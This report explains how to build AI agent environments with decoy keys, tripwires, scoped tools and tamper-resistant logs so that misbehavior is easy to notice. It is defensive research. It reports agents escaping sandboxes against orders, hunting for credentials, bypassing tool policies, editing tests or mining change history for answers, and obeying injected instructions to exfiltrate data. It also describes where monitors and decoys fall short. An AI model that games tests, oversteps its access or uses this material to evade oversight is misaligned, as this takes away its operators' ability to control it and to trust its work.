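# Designing environments so that misaligned agent behavior is easy to notice

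## What makes an agent's misbehavior noticeable

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools to read files, run commands, search the web and edit code. It often works for hours, usually with nobody checking each step. It can do things that its operators did not authorize and would object to, and they may never find out. Developers can watch the agent more closely, and they can also arrange its surroundings (its files, credentials, tools and logs) so that unwanted actions leave traces that ordinary work does not. Security engineers have done this against human intruders for forty years, and much of what they learned applies to agents.

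Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, a small program that runs part of the software and checks the result. The agent has a repository (the project's files and their change history), a shell for running commands, and a few credentials, such as access keys for the company's cloud account. The model only produces text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. The harness, the software around the model, runs each tool call and returns the result. Many harnesses run commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine with limited access to files and the network.

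A transcript is the complete record of a session. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. A flight-booking agent's transcript may end with the words "your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A monitor is the person, program or model that watches the agent's actions and raises alarms.

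### Deviations that look like work

Suppose a test fails because a database refuses the connection. The agent looks through the configuration files, as a competent engineer would, and opens one that holds an administrator's key the task doesn't need. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the permission system in its coding agent, describes a similar logged incident, in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Any one of those searches could pass for debugging. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and searching files also run without a safety check because they change nothing, so only searches through the shell are checked.

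The agent could instead make the test pass by changing the test. Sometimes that is the right fix, since tests contain mistakes too. Claude Code allows edits inside the project directory without a check because people can review them later through version control. This is sensible for most edits, but a weakened test is then one changed line among hundreds, next to a report that all tests pass, and it stays until somebody reads that line and questions it.

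An agent can reach outside its sandbox through an action that looks ordinary. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, relays OpenAI's account of a model that was told to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a gap in the sandbox, then submitted the results publicly on GitHub, following the repository's instructions for contributors. The hour of probing was strange, but submitting work on GitHub is routine in software development.

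Misbehavior is harder to notice in a session of several hundred tool calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, and the experimenters swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them more careless than an engineer working on a production system. On the other hand, the command was blatant, so reviewers may catch subtler misbehavior, such as editing a test, even less often.

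In the same experiment, Anthropic's classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands regardless of session length. But automated monitors need context to judge actions well. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that detectors did worst when they received only the actions. Two existing detectors flagged so many actions that about half of their flags were wrong. Anthropic's classifier originally received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's own prose and the tool results lowered its performance on overeager actions, while removing the user's messages made it block things the user had plainly asked for. The two projects' results differ on how much context helps, perhaps because a screen-based agent's clicks mean little without the screen. Monitors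 in both projects needed some context, and by August 2026 Anthropic had given its classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds uncommitted work.

The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behavior, or about nine actions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it correctly identified the danger (a deletion, say, or an overwritten history) but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because it is often easier to see what an agent did than to tell whether anyone had allowed it.

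### One action, several causes

Misaligned behavior is an action that the agent chooses and that its operators did not authorize and would object to. Suppose the agent used the administrator's key from the earlier example. It may have believed that the key belonged to the test database, which is an honest error. It may have obeyed an outsider's instructions to collect keys, hidden in a file in a downloaded package, which security researchers call prompt injection. It may have understood that the key was not part of the job and used it anyway to make the test pass. Or it may have wanted the key for some purpose of its own.

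Using the key to get the test passing is overreach, which Anthropic calls "overeager" behavior. It counts as misaligned behavior because the agent chose to do something nobody had allowed, even though it had no aim beyond the task. Anthropic reserves the term "misaligned model" for an agent with a goal of its own, and wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. Honest errors and obedience to planted instructions fall outside the definition of misaligned behavior. The OpenAI case is harder to classify. The model followed instructions in the repository that nobody had planted to mislead it, but it had clear orders to the contrary and worked around a barrier to disobey them.

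Misbehavior with different causes can look the same in a log. obormot's *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that agents with too many permissions, agents under an outsider's instructions and agents that someone has deliberately corrupted all reach for resources that nobody directed them to use. The cause hardly matters for blocking the action, but it matters a great deal when choosing a fix afterwards, because deleting a poisoned file deals with one injection and does nothing about a model that hunts for keys whenever it gets stuck. People can also set off alerts deliberately. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and that many of them came from the company's own staff provoking the models.

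### Decoys, tripwires and legible environments

If monitors mostly make mistakes about what an agent is authorized to do, it helps to build in cases where authorization is clear. A decoy is anything planted in an environment that no legitimate task requires touching, such as a fake administrator's key among the configuration files in the running example. A piece of decoy data whose use or appearance raises an alarm is called a honeytoken or canary token, while a honeypot is a decoy system or situation. With the fake key in place, the monitor no longer has to work out what the user meant by "fix the test", because no reading of that request involves the key. As obormot argues, it is easier to list a few objects a legitimate agent has no reason to touch than to describe everything it might do. However, an agent that searches the whole project for a word will read the decoy along with everything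 else, so using the key is much stronger evidence of misbehavior than reading it.

A tripwire is a check that fires when the agent crosses a defined boundary, whether the thing behind it is real or fake. The developer could set one on any change to the test directory, or on any connection from the sandbox to an unlisted address. Real boundaries have real reasons to be crossed, so tripwires produce false alarms, meaning alarms set off by an agent doing its task properly. (AI policy uses the same word for something else. For the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a tripwire is a level of AI capability that should trigger costly safety measures.)

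In a legible environment, authorized and unauthorized work leave visibly different traces. For example, the harness might issue a key that works only for the current task, so that any other key stands out in the log. The project might also require changes to tests to be submitted separately from changes to the program. Neither measure raises an alarm by itself, but both make the log quicker to review, which matters when it runs to hundreds of steps.

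An agent that edits the test never touches the fake key, so the key doesn't reveal the edit. This is a problem of coverage, the share of misaligned sessions that would set off at least one alarm. A decoy can cause almost no false alarms and still have poor coverage.

### Where the ideas come from

One of the earliest documented cases involved all three approaches. In August 1986 an intruder got into computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. As Stoll recounts in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988), the staff noticed because someone had created an account with no billing address, and an accounting program could not balance its books. The ledger was legible, though nobody had designed it as a trap. Stoll and his colleagues then set alarms on the incoming lines that fired whenever someone used a stolen account name. To keep the intruder connected long enough for a telephone trace,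 they wrote fictitious memos about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program, and put alarms on those too. He found the files and spent more than an hour reading them while technicians completed the trace. Over ten months he attacked about 450 computers and entered more than 30, and almost nobody else detected him.

At AT&T Bell Laboratories, Bill Cheswick ran fake services on the company's internet gateway and left a bogus password file there as bait. The passwords, once cracked, spelled out "why are you wasting your time". In *An Evening with Berferd*, Cheswick describes mailing the file to an intruder in January 1991. Five days later, he heard from an administrator in France who had found it in a hijacked account. Cheswick noted that fetching the file was not proof of bad intent, because people who did so during a long session were sometimes only checking whether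 transfers worked.

*Honeypots* (Spitzner, 2003) gives the standard definition of a honeypot as a "resource whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource". Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a honeypot, so any contact is suspect, and ten alerts a day can replace ten thousand. Spitzner listed two weaknesses. A honeypot has a "limited view" because it records only what touches it, and an intruder may take it over and use it to harm other systems. The word "honeytoken" dates from the same year. Spitzner's reply in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS* (2003), a mailing-list thread, quotes Augusto Paes de Barros, who asked why decoys had to be machines or networks when accounts and documents would also work. For example, a hospital can add a record for a nonexistent patient and investigate any employee who opens it.

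Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 13*, his tripwires test a system without its knowledge and shut it down if its behavior, its abilities or the content of its processing crosses some boundary. Developers might add honeypots to tempt an undesirable AI into revealing itself. The guide suggests that such controls may only stall a superintelligence until a better method is available.

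Stoll's intruder had no legitimate reason to be on the machine, so everything he did there was evidence. A coding agent's misbehavior is harder to notice because the agent has legitimate work in the same directories that hold the decoys, often with all of its operator's permissions. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, notes that even in ordinary network logs, separating malicious from benign activity is slow, expert work, partly because a single entry rarely holds enough information. Agents add a large volume of legitimate activity that looks much like snooping.

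### Live traps, tests and what each can show

Honeypots now serve two purposes in AI work. In a live system, the decoy sits beside real tasks, and an alarm means that something has happened and someone must investigate it. In a test, researchers give an agent a realistic but staged opportunity to misbehave, with nothing real at stake, and measure how often it does so over many runs. The measured rate is reliable only if the staging is convincing, because a model that recognizes it is probably in a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The absence of alarms from a live decoy is also hard to interpret, since the agents may be behaving, the decoy may be in the wrong place, or the agents may have learned to avoid it.

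Engineers' accounts show which of these designs people can build, but seldom how often they work. Theorists can work out what an alarm would prove under stated assumptions about how agents behave. In experiments, researchers can compare human intruders who faced decoys with those who did not, though fear and fatigue may affect people's behavior in ways that do not apply to models.

Experiments with AI agents and monitors give the most precise numbers, but only for invented situations. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after engineers strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its models would do unprompted.

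Incident records describe real events, but they include only what someone noticed. Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under the classifier. Neither figure includes sessions in which an agent did damage without setting off a flag.

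## Design practice: decoys and tripwires in files, credentials and tools

A decoy raises an alarm only if touching it leaves a record that somebody watches. In the running example, an agent that can't connect to the test database might list the configuration files, read one that holds a fake administrator key, load the key into a program and log in with it. An engineer can attach the alarm to any of these steps. An alarm on an earlier step leaves more time to respond, but an agent doing honest work is also more likely to set it off.

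### Fake keys

A decoy key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, usually raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. The security company Thinkst offers such keys through its free Canarytokens service. The developer enters an email address and a note about where the key will go, and the service creates a real AWS user and provides that user's key. The developer then leaves the key somewhere plausible, such as a "backup" profile inside the real credentials file, as Zeltser suggests in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*. If anyone tries the key, AWS records the attempt in CloudTrail, its log of account activity. Thinkst monitors that log and emails the developer.

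Zeltser estimates that the log adds a delay of 2 to 30 minutes, which is slow compared with automated attacks. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot User-Agent*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting fake AWS keys on a group of decoy machines. A thief's script collected 17 sets of keys from one machine and tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds. That was an ordinary script, but an agent stuck on a login error could try a key just as quickly.

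Snare, a tool that obormot reviews, sends an alert one step earlier. Before a program can use a stored key, it has to find the key's entry in the configuration and load the secret. Snare attaches a small command to that step, which runs on the same machine and sends the alert before any request goes to Amazon. Snare has decoys for 18 kinds of credential, including OpenAI and Anthropic keys. However, software can access a credential in several ways, and obormot warns that some are harder to observe.

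### Documents and addresses that call home

Other decoys raise an alarm by making an outgoing connection. A Word or PDF honeytoken contains a beacon, a link that sends a request when someone opens the document. Zeltser suggests file names such as "budget-final.docx".

A decoy hostname relies on the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. The developer puts a unique, invented hostname in a configuration file as if it belonged to a database server. A program that tries to connect must first look up the name, and that lookup reaches a DNS server that the honeytoken service controls. The lookup triggers the alarm even if the program never connects.

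The simplest version is a web address in a project's README file or in the instructions for its AI agents, perhaps labeled "admin dashboard". Zeltser considers these the honeytokens most prone to false alarms, because people click on links and automated build systems fetch any address they find. A coding agent that reads the project's documentation before starting work would probably fetch the address too.

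All of these decoys need internet access, so a sandbox that blocks outgoing traffic also stops their alerts. The operator would instead have to watch the sandbox's network log, where the failed lookup should still appear.

### Decoy tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting models to tools. The harness connects to each MCP server listed in a configuration file and shows the model that server's tools, which the model may then call. Thinkst's decoy MCP server offers tools that appear to hand out credentials for other services. The developer adds it to the configuration file and chooses whether connecting to the server or calling one of its tools raises the alarm.

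Thinkst recommends the connection alarm for organizations that don't use MCP, where a connection means that some agent has found the file and acted on it. In an organization that does use MCP, a harness may contact every listed server whenever it starts, so the connection alarm could go off each time a developer starts work. For those organizations, Thinkst recommends the call alarm, which fires only after the client has opened a session, listed the tools and tried to call one.

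Thinkst and Zeltser both advise developers to leave the decoy server disabled for their own agents. This makes sense for catching intruders, who will read the configuration file and connect anyway. It makes less sense for catching misbehavior by the agent itself, because the agent would never see the decoy tools in its normal list and could set off the alarm only by reading the configuration file and contacting the server on its own initiative.

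Agents can do this, as a demonstration by Thinkst showed. Company policy had disabled MCP in the VS Code editor, but the editor's agent read the file and wrote its own network commands to list the decoy tools. When a person asked it to call one, it did, which set off the alarm. The alarm was justified because the agent had bypassed the policy, even though a person had requested the call.

Decoy's *Anatomy of a tripwire* describes a product that shows the agent fake tools alongside the real ones. The fake tools' names suggest drastic powers, such as exporting private keys or disabling a firewall rule. The agent sees these tools in every session, so an alarm is meaningful only when the agent calls one.

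Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a network service that offers visiting agents help and raises an alarm when one starts to interact. Every attacking agent in the company's own tests interacted with it. But an agent with an innocent task might also accept an offer of help, so this seems a poor way to detect misaligned behavior.

### Strings that block the model

In December 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, published *Containing AI agents with honeytokens*, a design in which reading a decoy alone stops the agent. It combines planted strings with inference hooks, which let an organization inspect each request before the model starts computing a reply. Anthropic had introduced the hooks for a different purpose, which its *Inference hooks* describes as stopping employees from sending confidential data to the model.

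The method relies on the harness sending the model the conversation so far, including the output of the latest command. Suppose the operator has written a random string into a file outside the sandbox, and the agent finds a way out and prints that file. The harness adds the file's contents to the next request. That request goes first to the organization's server, which checks the text against a list of such strings, finds a match and blocks the request. The model never receives it, so it can't choose a next step. However, the command that read the file has already run, along with anything else the agent did in the same step.

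Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes*, lists the recommended places for the strings:

- directories outside the part of the file system that the sandbox shares
- keys within the stored secrets of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines
- the hostnames of servers where agents should never run
- network services outside the agent's assigned scope

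In each case the agent has to cross a boundary to read the string, so it won't find a decoy just by searching its own project folder thoroughly. This removes the main innocent explanation for reading one.

Anthropic recommends random strings of at least eight characters. Eight random lowercase letters and digits have about 2.8 trillion combinations, so ordinary text will almost never contain a given one by chance. The strings should also be short, because harnesses often cut off long command output and a truncated string wouldn't match. According to Anthropic's documentation, the hook never receives raw files or images, so the decoy also has to reach the prompt as text.

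Some agents hand parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of a model with their own conversations. If a hook stops a subagent, the parent may look for a way around the error. Anthropic's reference software therefore includes the detected string in the subagent's error message by default. When the parent copies that message into its next request, the hook blocks the parent too.

This also means that anyone who learns a string can use it against the organization by putting it in material that the organization's agents read, since every request containing it would fail. Each organization's strings apply only to its own traffic, which limits the damage, and the remedy is to replace the exposed string. An engineer could also cause the problem by accident, because pasting a string into a bug report makes the report unreadable to the organization's agents.

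The operator also has to decide what happens when the checking server fails. Anthropic's settings can either block requests, which stops everyone's work, or let them through without inspection, which turns the tripwires off. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the server. TrueFoundry, whose software can act as the checking server, gives a default time limit of five seconds per verdict and advises customers to start in "shadow mode" before they let the hook block anything.

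Most of the other decoys only send an alert, which is a serious limitation if nobody reads it in time. However, an alert can't interrupt legitimate work, while a mistaken block can end a session that has been running for hours. Blocking an agent for reading a decoy therefore seems reasonable when the decoy is a string outside a sandbox, but risky when it is a fake key in the project folder. Organizations can also have the hook check tool calls before they run, according to Anthropic's documentation. A server could in principle use this to stop a command that contains a fake key while still letting the agent read the file that holds it.

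The hook covers only agents whose requests go through the organization's own Claude account, so it misses an outside attacker's agent. Tracebit's *Context bombs* describes a decoy for such agents, a string that triggers the attacking model's safety training so that it refuses to continue. Tracebit, which sells decoys, reports that this cut complete takeovers of a test cloud account from 36% of runs to 1%. For an operator's own agents, checking for an exact match on a server looks more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model to refuse.

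### Placement and believability

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response* on September 16, 2026. According to *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026), it was the agency's first guidance on deploying decoys. CISA is concerned about intruders who use valid credentials and software already on the machine. Operators of AI agents have much the same problem, because an agent's credentials are also valid.

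*CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes CISA's advice on tripwires. A good tripwire reflects a known threat, differs from normal behavior, shows up in the organization's existing monitoring, and has a clear response procedure. CISA suggests fake administrator credentials, a fake spreadsheet on a monitored shared drive, and an alert whenever someone runs PowerShell, a command-line program, on workstations whose users don't need it. The PowerShell alert involves no fake object and carries over easily to agents. For example, an alert could fire whenever an agent that only writes documentation runs the command that releases software to customers, which it has no need for.

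CISA lists three uses for decoys: exposing intruders, hampering them, and drawing them into a controlled environment to study them. It treats the third as a later step that needs isolated infrastructure and skilled staff. A decoy also must not give an intruder a route to real systems. Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, a page on the decoy entry in the US government's catalog of security controls, adds that some uses may call for legal advice first.

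CISA also describes breadcrumbs, which are references in files or saved connections that lead an intruder to the decoy. These can easily mislead honest agents too. For example, Zeltser suggests putting a fake AWS key in a README and describing it as "admin" credentials for diagnostics. The key would tempt a human thief, but an honest agent diagnosing a storage fault could fairly conclude that it was there for that purpose. An agent's use of a decoy is weaker evidence of misalignment when the decoy looks like an invitation. A better decoy for an operator's own agents would look real but plainly belong to someone else's job.

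A decoy still has to look real, and on this point the advice on deceiving human intruders does apply to agents. The research organization MITRE (2021) recommends "pocket litter", the documents, accounts and browser history that make a decoy system look as though people use it. Zeltser notes that researchers have cataloged recognizable features of the keys and files that Thinkst hosts, and suggests that organizations facing sophisticated attackers run the service themselves.

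*Calibrated Bait*, a mathematical analysis by the economist Gans (2026), identifies a drawback of making decoy keys believable. A defender who values detection highly wants intruders to be just confident enough that a key is real to use it, but that is also when they gain the most from checking. Under some conditions, making checks easier reduces the number of decoys that intruders trigger without reducing attacks on genuine keys. An operator could then mistake a fall in alerts for an improvement. Gans assumes that intruders weigh gains and losses exactly, which language models may not do, but operators who treat few alerts as good news run the same risk with them.

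Coverage also depends on where the decoys are. Obormot points out that people place them by hand in the usual locations, so an agent directed to a custom configuration folder may never encounter one. Decoy's product avoids giving every machine the same traps. It has more than 40 templates for fake tools and installs six by default, with the selection varying by installation, so an attacker who has studied one developer's machine will find different tools on the next. But the selection stays the same on any one machine, so an agent that works there every day always sees the same six. Replacing them from time to time would help, as it does for a leaked string.

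### Who knows, and what the alert records

Operators have to decide whether to announce their decoys. In *CISA's new decoy guidance*, Tracebit reports that the security team at Cresta, one of its customers, told the people testing its defenses that decoys were present, and the testers doubled the length of their engagement. Tracebit also reports that attacking AI agents did much worse at compromising accounts when it told them about decoys. Tracebit sells decoys, and both results concern attackers. If they carry over to an operator's own agents, an announcement might prevent some misbehavior, but the operator would learn less about what the agents do when they expect no decoys.

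On a shared machine, obormot warns, a developer may come across a planted credential and use it for real work. Telling all staff about the decoys prevents this, but the list of decoys must then stay out of any file the agents can read. Blocking strings add a practical reason beyond secrecy, since an agent that opened the list would immediately trigger the hook.

A basic Canarytokens alert gives the time of the request, the network address it came from and the type of software that made it. The address helps trace an intruder, but it does little to distinguish a developer from an agent when both work on the same laptop under the same account. Thinkst's MCP alert adds the name of the tool and the developer's note about where the file was. Decoy records the call's arguments, the surrounding tool calls and, if it can reconstruct it, the prompt that led to the call. Of these, only Decoy's record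 would help much in telling overreach from an honest error or from obedience to planted instructions. With the simpler decoys, the operator has to match the time of the alert to the agent's transcript, which would be easier if each sandbox had a different decoy.

### The claim of no false alarms

Decoy advertises "zero false positives" and calls this a mathematical property of the setup, arguing that no legitimate task ever requires its fake tools. The company gives no count of sessions or alarms to support the claim, and the premise is false for some users. One fake tool supposedly replaces a master encryption key. If an administrator asks an agent to replace that key, the agent is right to call the tool, and the alarm is false. The claim holds only where nobody gives agents that kind of work. CISA's wording for honeytokens, which Tracebit quotes, is more careful: "Any interaction strongly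 suggests malicious or otherwise unauthorized activity."

Even that is too strong for decoys that agents can read during ordinary work. Thinkst observes that models will "gladly ingest any data they come across", and considers this an advantage because it makes attacking agents easy to catch. But an operator's own agents read just as widely, so inside the project folder, only an alarm triggered by using a decoy, rather than reading it, is much evidence of misbehavior. On a shared machine, a colleague could trigger that alarm too. Obormot's solution is to give agents their own machines.

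All of these decoys are feasible and most need few resources, but the design documents are weak evidence of how well they work. The vendors' trials mostly used agents that had been told to attack. Anthropic's figure that its strings would have interrupted 93% of recorded sandbox escapes comes from replaying sessions in deliberately weakened sandboxes. An operator can measure false alarms by having the decoys report without blocking during a few weeks of normal work. Obormot considers these alarms useful too, because they show which files and keys legitimate agents try to access, and therefore which permissions to remove.

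## Design practice: repositories, tool interfaces and logs that show deviations

An agent that weakens a test never touches a decoy, so the only evidence is in the record of its ordinary work. Developers can arrange that work to make the record easier to read. Chan and colleagues made an early case for this in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which assesses three measures: identifiers that show which agents took part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. The paper describes versions of each that differ in how much they reveal and how intrusively they collect data. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that developers can build agents to record their own activity automatically, an advantage over human staff. However, agents work at a speed and scale that traditional monitoring can't match.

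*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviews 63 public documents about agents, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes. Monitoring or traces were clearly present in 37 of them, and readers could often tell what an agent had done. But a logged call doesn't show who authorized it, which is what a reviewer most needs to know and what Anthropic's classifier most often got wrong.

### One edit in two repositories

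Suppose the failing test checks a refund. The program returns 19.99, the test expects 20.00, and the agent makes the test pass by changing the expected amount. In the first repository, the agent has a general shell, works under the account of a developer named Dana, and can write anywhere in the project. The harness saves its commands to a file in the project folder. That file contains these lines:

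```
14:02:11  dana  shell  sed -i 's/20.00/19.99/' tests/test_refund.py
14:02:14  dana  shell  pytest -q                              212 passed
14:02:40  dana  shell  git commit -am "Fix refund rounding"   9 files changed
```

The first line records the edit as a find-and-replace command, but a reviewer has to know the syntax, notice that the file is a test, and work out whether anyone had allowed the change. Hundreds of other shell commands in the log look similar. The account name doesn't show whether Dana or the agent ran the command, and the edit ends up in a commit with eight other files. The agent could also change the log, since it can write to the log's folder.

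The second repository differs in several ways:

- The agent has named tools for reading files, editing files, running tests and proposing a change to a test, but no shell.
- Before the agent starts, the harness records the task's scope, which here allows edits only in the payments folder.
- The agent has its own account and a key that expires when the task ends.
- It can read the tests and configuration but can't change them.
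- Each change it submits must be small and deal with one problem.
- The harness sends the log to another machine, which accepts new entries but never alters old ones.

If the agent tries the same edit here, the log contains this:

```
14:02:11  agent-41  task-873  edit_file            tests/test_refund.py   DENIED: scope is src/payments/
14:02:19  agent-41  task-873  propose_test_change  20.00 -> 19.99         WAITING for dana
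```

A simple program can find the refusal without judging what the agent intended. The second line gives Dana a question she can answer in a few seconds, so the task loses little time if the test was wrong. The refusal alone is weak evidence of misbehavior, because an honest agent may not have known the tests were off limits. It is stronger evidence if the harness gives the agent its scope at the start.

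The second design doesn't catch everything. The agent could add a special case to the refund code that returns 20.00 for the exact purchase in the test. That edit is within the scope, so the log would contain only a permitted edit and a passing test. A reviewer has to read the code to catch this. Small changes help, because an odd special case is easier to notice in a four-line change than in one that covers nine files.

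Making the tests read-only also takes some care, because the agent's own code runs whenever the tests run and could alter the test files from inside the program. The harness can avoid this by running the tests from a separate copy that the agent's code can't change. Read access can also be a problem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) mentions that Claude once searched a project's change history for the answers to a coding test.

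### Narrow tools and declared scope

The choice of tools largely determines how much a reviewer has to interpret. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that two sets of actions may let an agent do the same work but differ greatly in how easily people can inspect or reverse the results. Mouse clicks are the hardest to interpret, since a click that confirms a deletion can look like any other click in the log. A shell command is more informative, though one command can do almost anything. A call to a tool named "propose_test_change" needs little interpretation because the name describes the action.

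But narrower tools make the agent less useful. Without a shell, it can't write a quick script to reproduce a bug or install a program that would help find one. Anthropic considers coding agents of limited use without access to the user's files, shell and network. In the company's web chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where it can do little damage but can't reach the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions. One compromise would be to allow a shell inside a sandbox for experiments and to require named tools for anything with effects outside it, such as submitting code or sending data. The shell commands would still be harder to read in the log than the named tool calls, but they would be confined to the sandbox, where mistakes matter least.

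A monitor can compare an agent's actions more reliably with a declared scope than with the user's phrasing. But a declared scope also creates false alarms when a task turns out to be larger than expected. The refund bug might come from a rounding function shared across the company, and an agent that finds it there would be flagged for good work. If developers respond by declaring very broad scopes, the comparison stops being useful.

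The scope is also unreliable if the person who sets it has been deceived. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so a classifier that relies on the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of reach.

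### Identities and logs

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. It keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, which instead receives a token with limited permissions that lasts for one session. An administrator can revoke that token without locking the user out, and anyone reading a log can tell the agent's requests from the user's.

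An identity shows which agent acted but may not show what caused the action. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on securing agents that use tools on their own, recommends traces that show what the agent saw, what it decided, what authority it used and which outside component influenced it. Without such traces, the paper argues, investigators have trouble distinguishing prompt injection from a harmful mistake. In the refund example, a comment hidden in a downloaded package might have contained an instruction to change the test. A log of tool calls alone would look the same whether the agent followed that instruction or changed the test on its own, so the log also needs to include what the agent read.

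*Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that the software for building agents should produce "structured, integrity-protected evidence by default". Structured entries have fixed fields, such as the agent, task, tool and result, so that a program can search them. A common protection is to include in each entry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that deleting or changing an entry causes a mismatch in the codes. However, an agent with full control of the file could recompute all the codes, so the log belongs on a machine where the agent has no write access.

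### Approval prompts

Many developers have instead relied on asking the user before each risky action. Claude Code originally allowed the agent to read files freely but required approval for edits, shell commands and network access. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them, an effect it calls approval fatigue.

A 93% approval rate fits with Anthropic's later experiment, in which paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but it doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably fine. Prompts also make poor records, because a logged approval shows that somebody clicked a button, which is weak evidence that they understood and agreed to the command.

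Anthropic responded with a sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for signs that a session is going wrong instead of checking each step, which works only if those signs are visible. Anthropic expects this kind of monitoring to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

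### When isolation hides the agent

Cowork's users are less likely to understand shell commands, so Anthropic relied on a virtual machine instead of approvals. The agent's code can reach the folder the user selects and little else on the computer. When companies evaluated the product, their security teams asked why their monitoring software couldn't show what the agent was doing. The software normally inspects programs and files on the user's computer, but it detected the virtual machine only as a single process and couldn't inspect its contents.

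Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork, but it acknowledges that reading logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. The difficulty is partly one of engineering. A harness outside the virtual machine can record every tool call it passes in, but activity inside the machine is harder to capture. If the agent runs a script, the harness records the command, but not the script's individual file changes unless software inside the machine reports them. An agent that took control of the machine could interfere with those reports.

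Cowork allowed network connections only to approved domains, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs in order to work. Someone outside Anthropic showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The network filter let the data through because the address was approved. Anthropic describes the same difficulty when poisoned tool results mislead an agent, because the log afterwards "just shows a successful, authorized API call".

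This was prompt injection, but an agent that chose to send data out would have left the same record. Anthropic's fix was a filter that rejects any request without the session's own token. The filter had to go inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. The case suggests that other operators' network logs should record whose account received the data as well as the destination address.

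### What a monitor needs to see

Researchers have measured how much detection depends on what the monitor receives. Most of this work concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. They gave monitors three views of the same runs. One contained only the reasoning, another only the tool calls, their results and the final answer, and the third everything.

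The score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while random guessing scores 0.25. Across a suite of 13 evaluations, monitors given only the reasoning did much better than those given only the actions, and monitors given everything generally did best.

The type of test explains some of this gap. In several of the evaluations, the monitor had to tell whether a hint or a user's opinion had influenced an answer, something an action log can hardly show. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor that read only the answers missed 55.4% of the cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint. In 11.8% of all cases where the hint influenced the answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint.

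*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, used tasks closer to real agent work. METR had agents complete a software task while secretly doing a second one, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. It set each monitor to flag 5% of innocent runs. In figures METR corrected in July 2026, monitors caught GPT-5 in 52% of runs on average when they could not see its reasoning and 80% when they could. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, possibly because METR had only summaries of its reasoning. These are rough estimates because METR used just six main tasks and nine secret ones.

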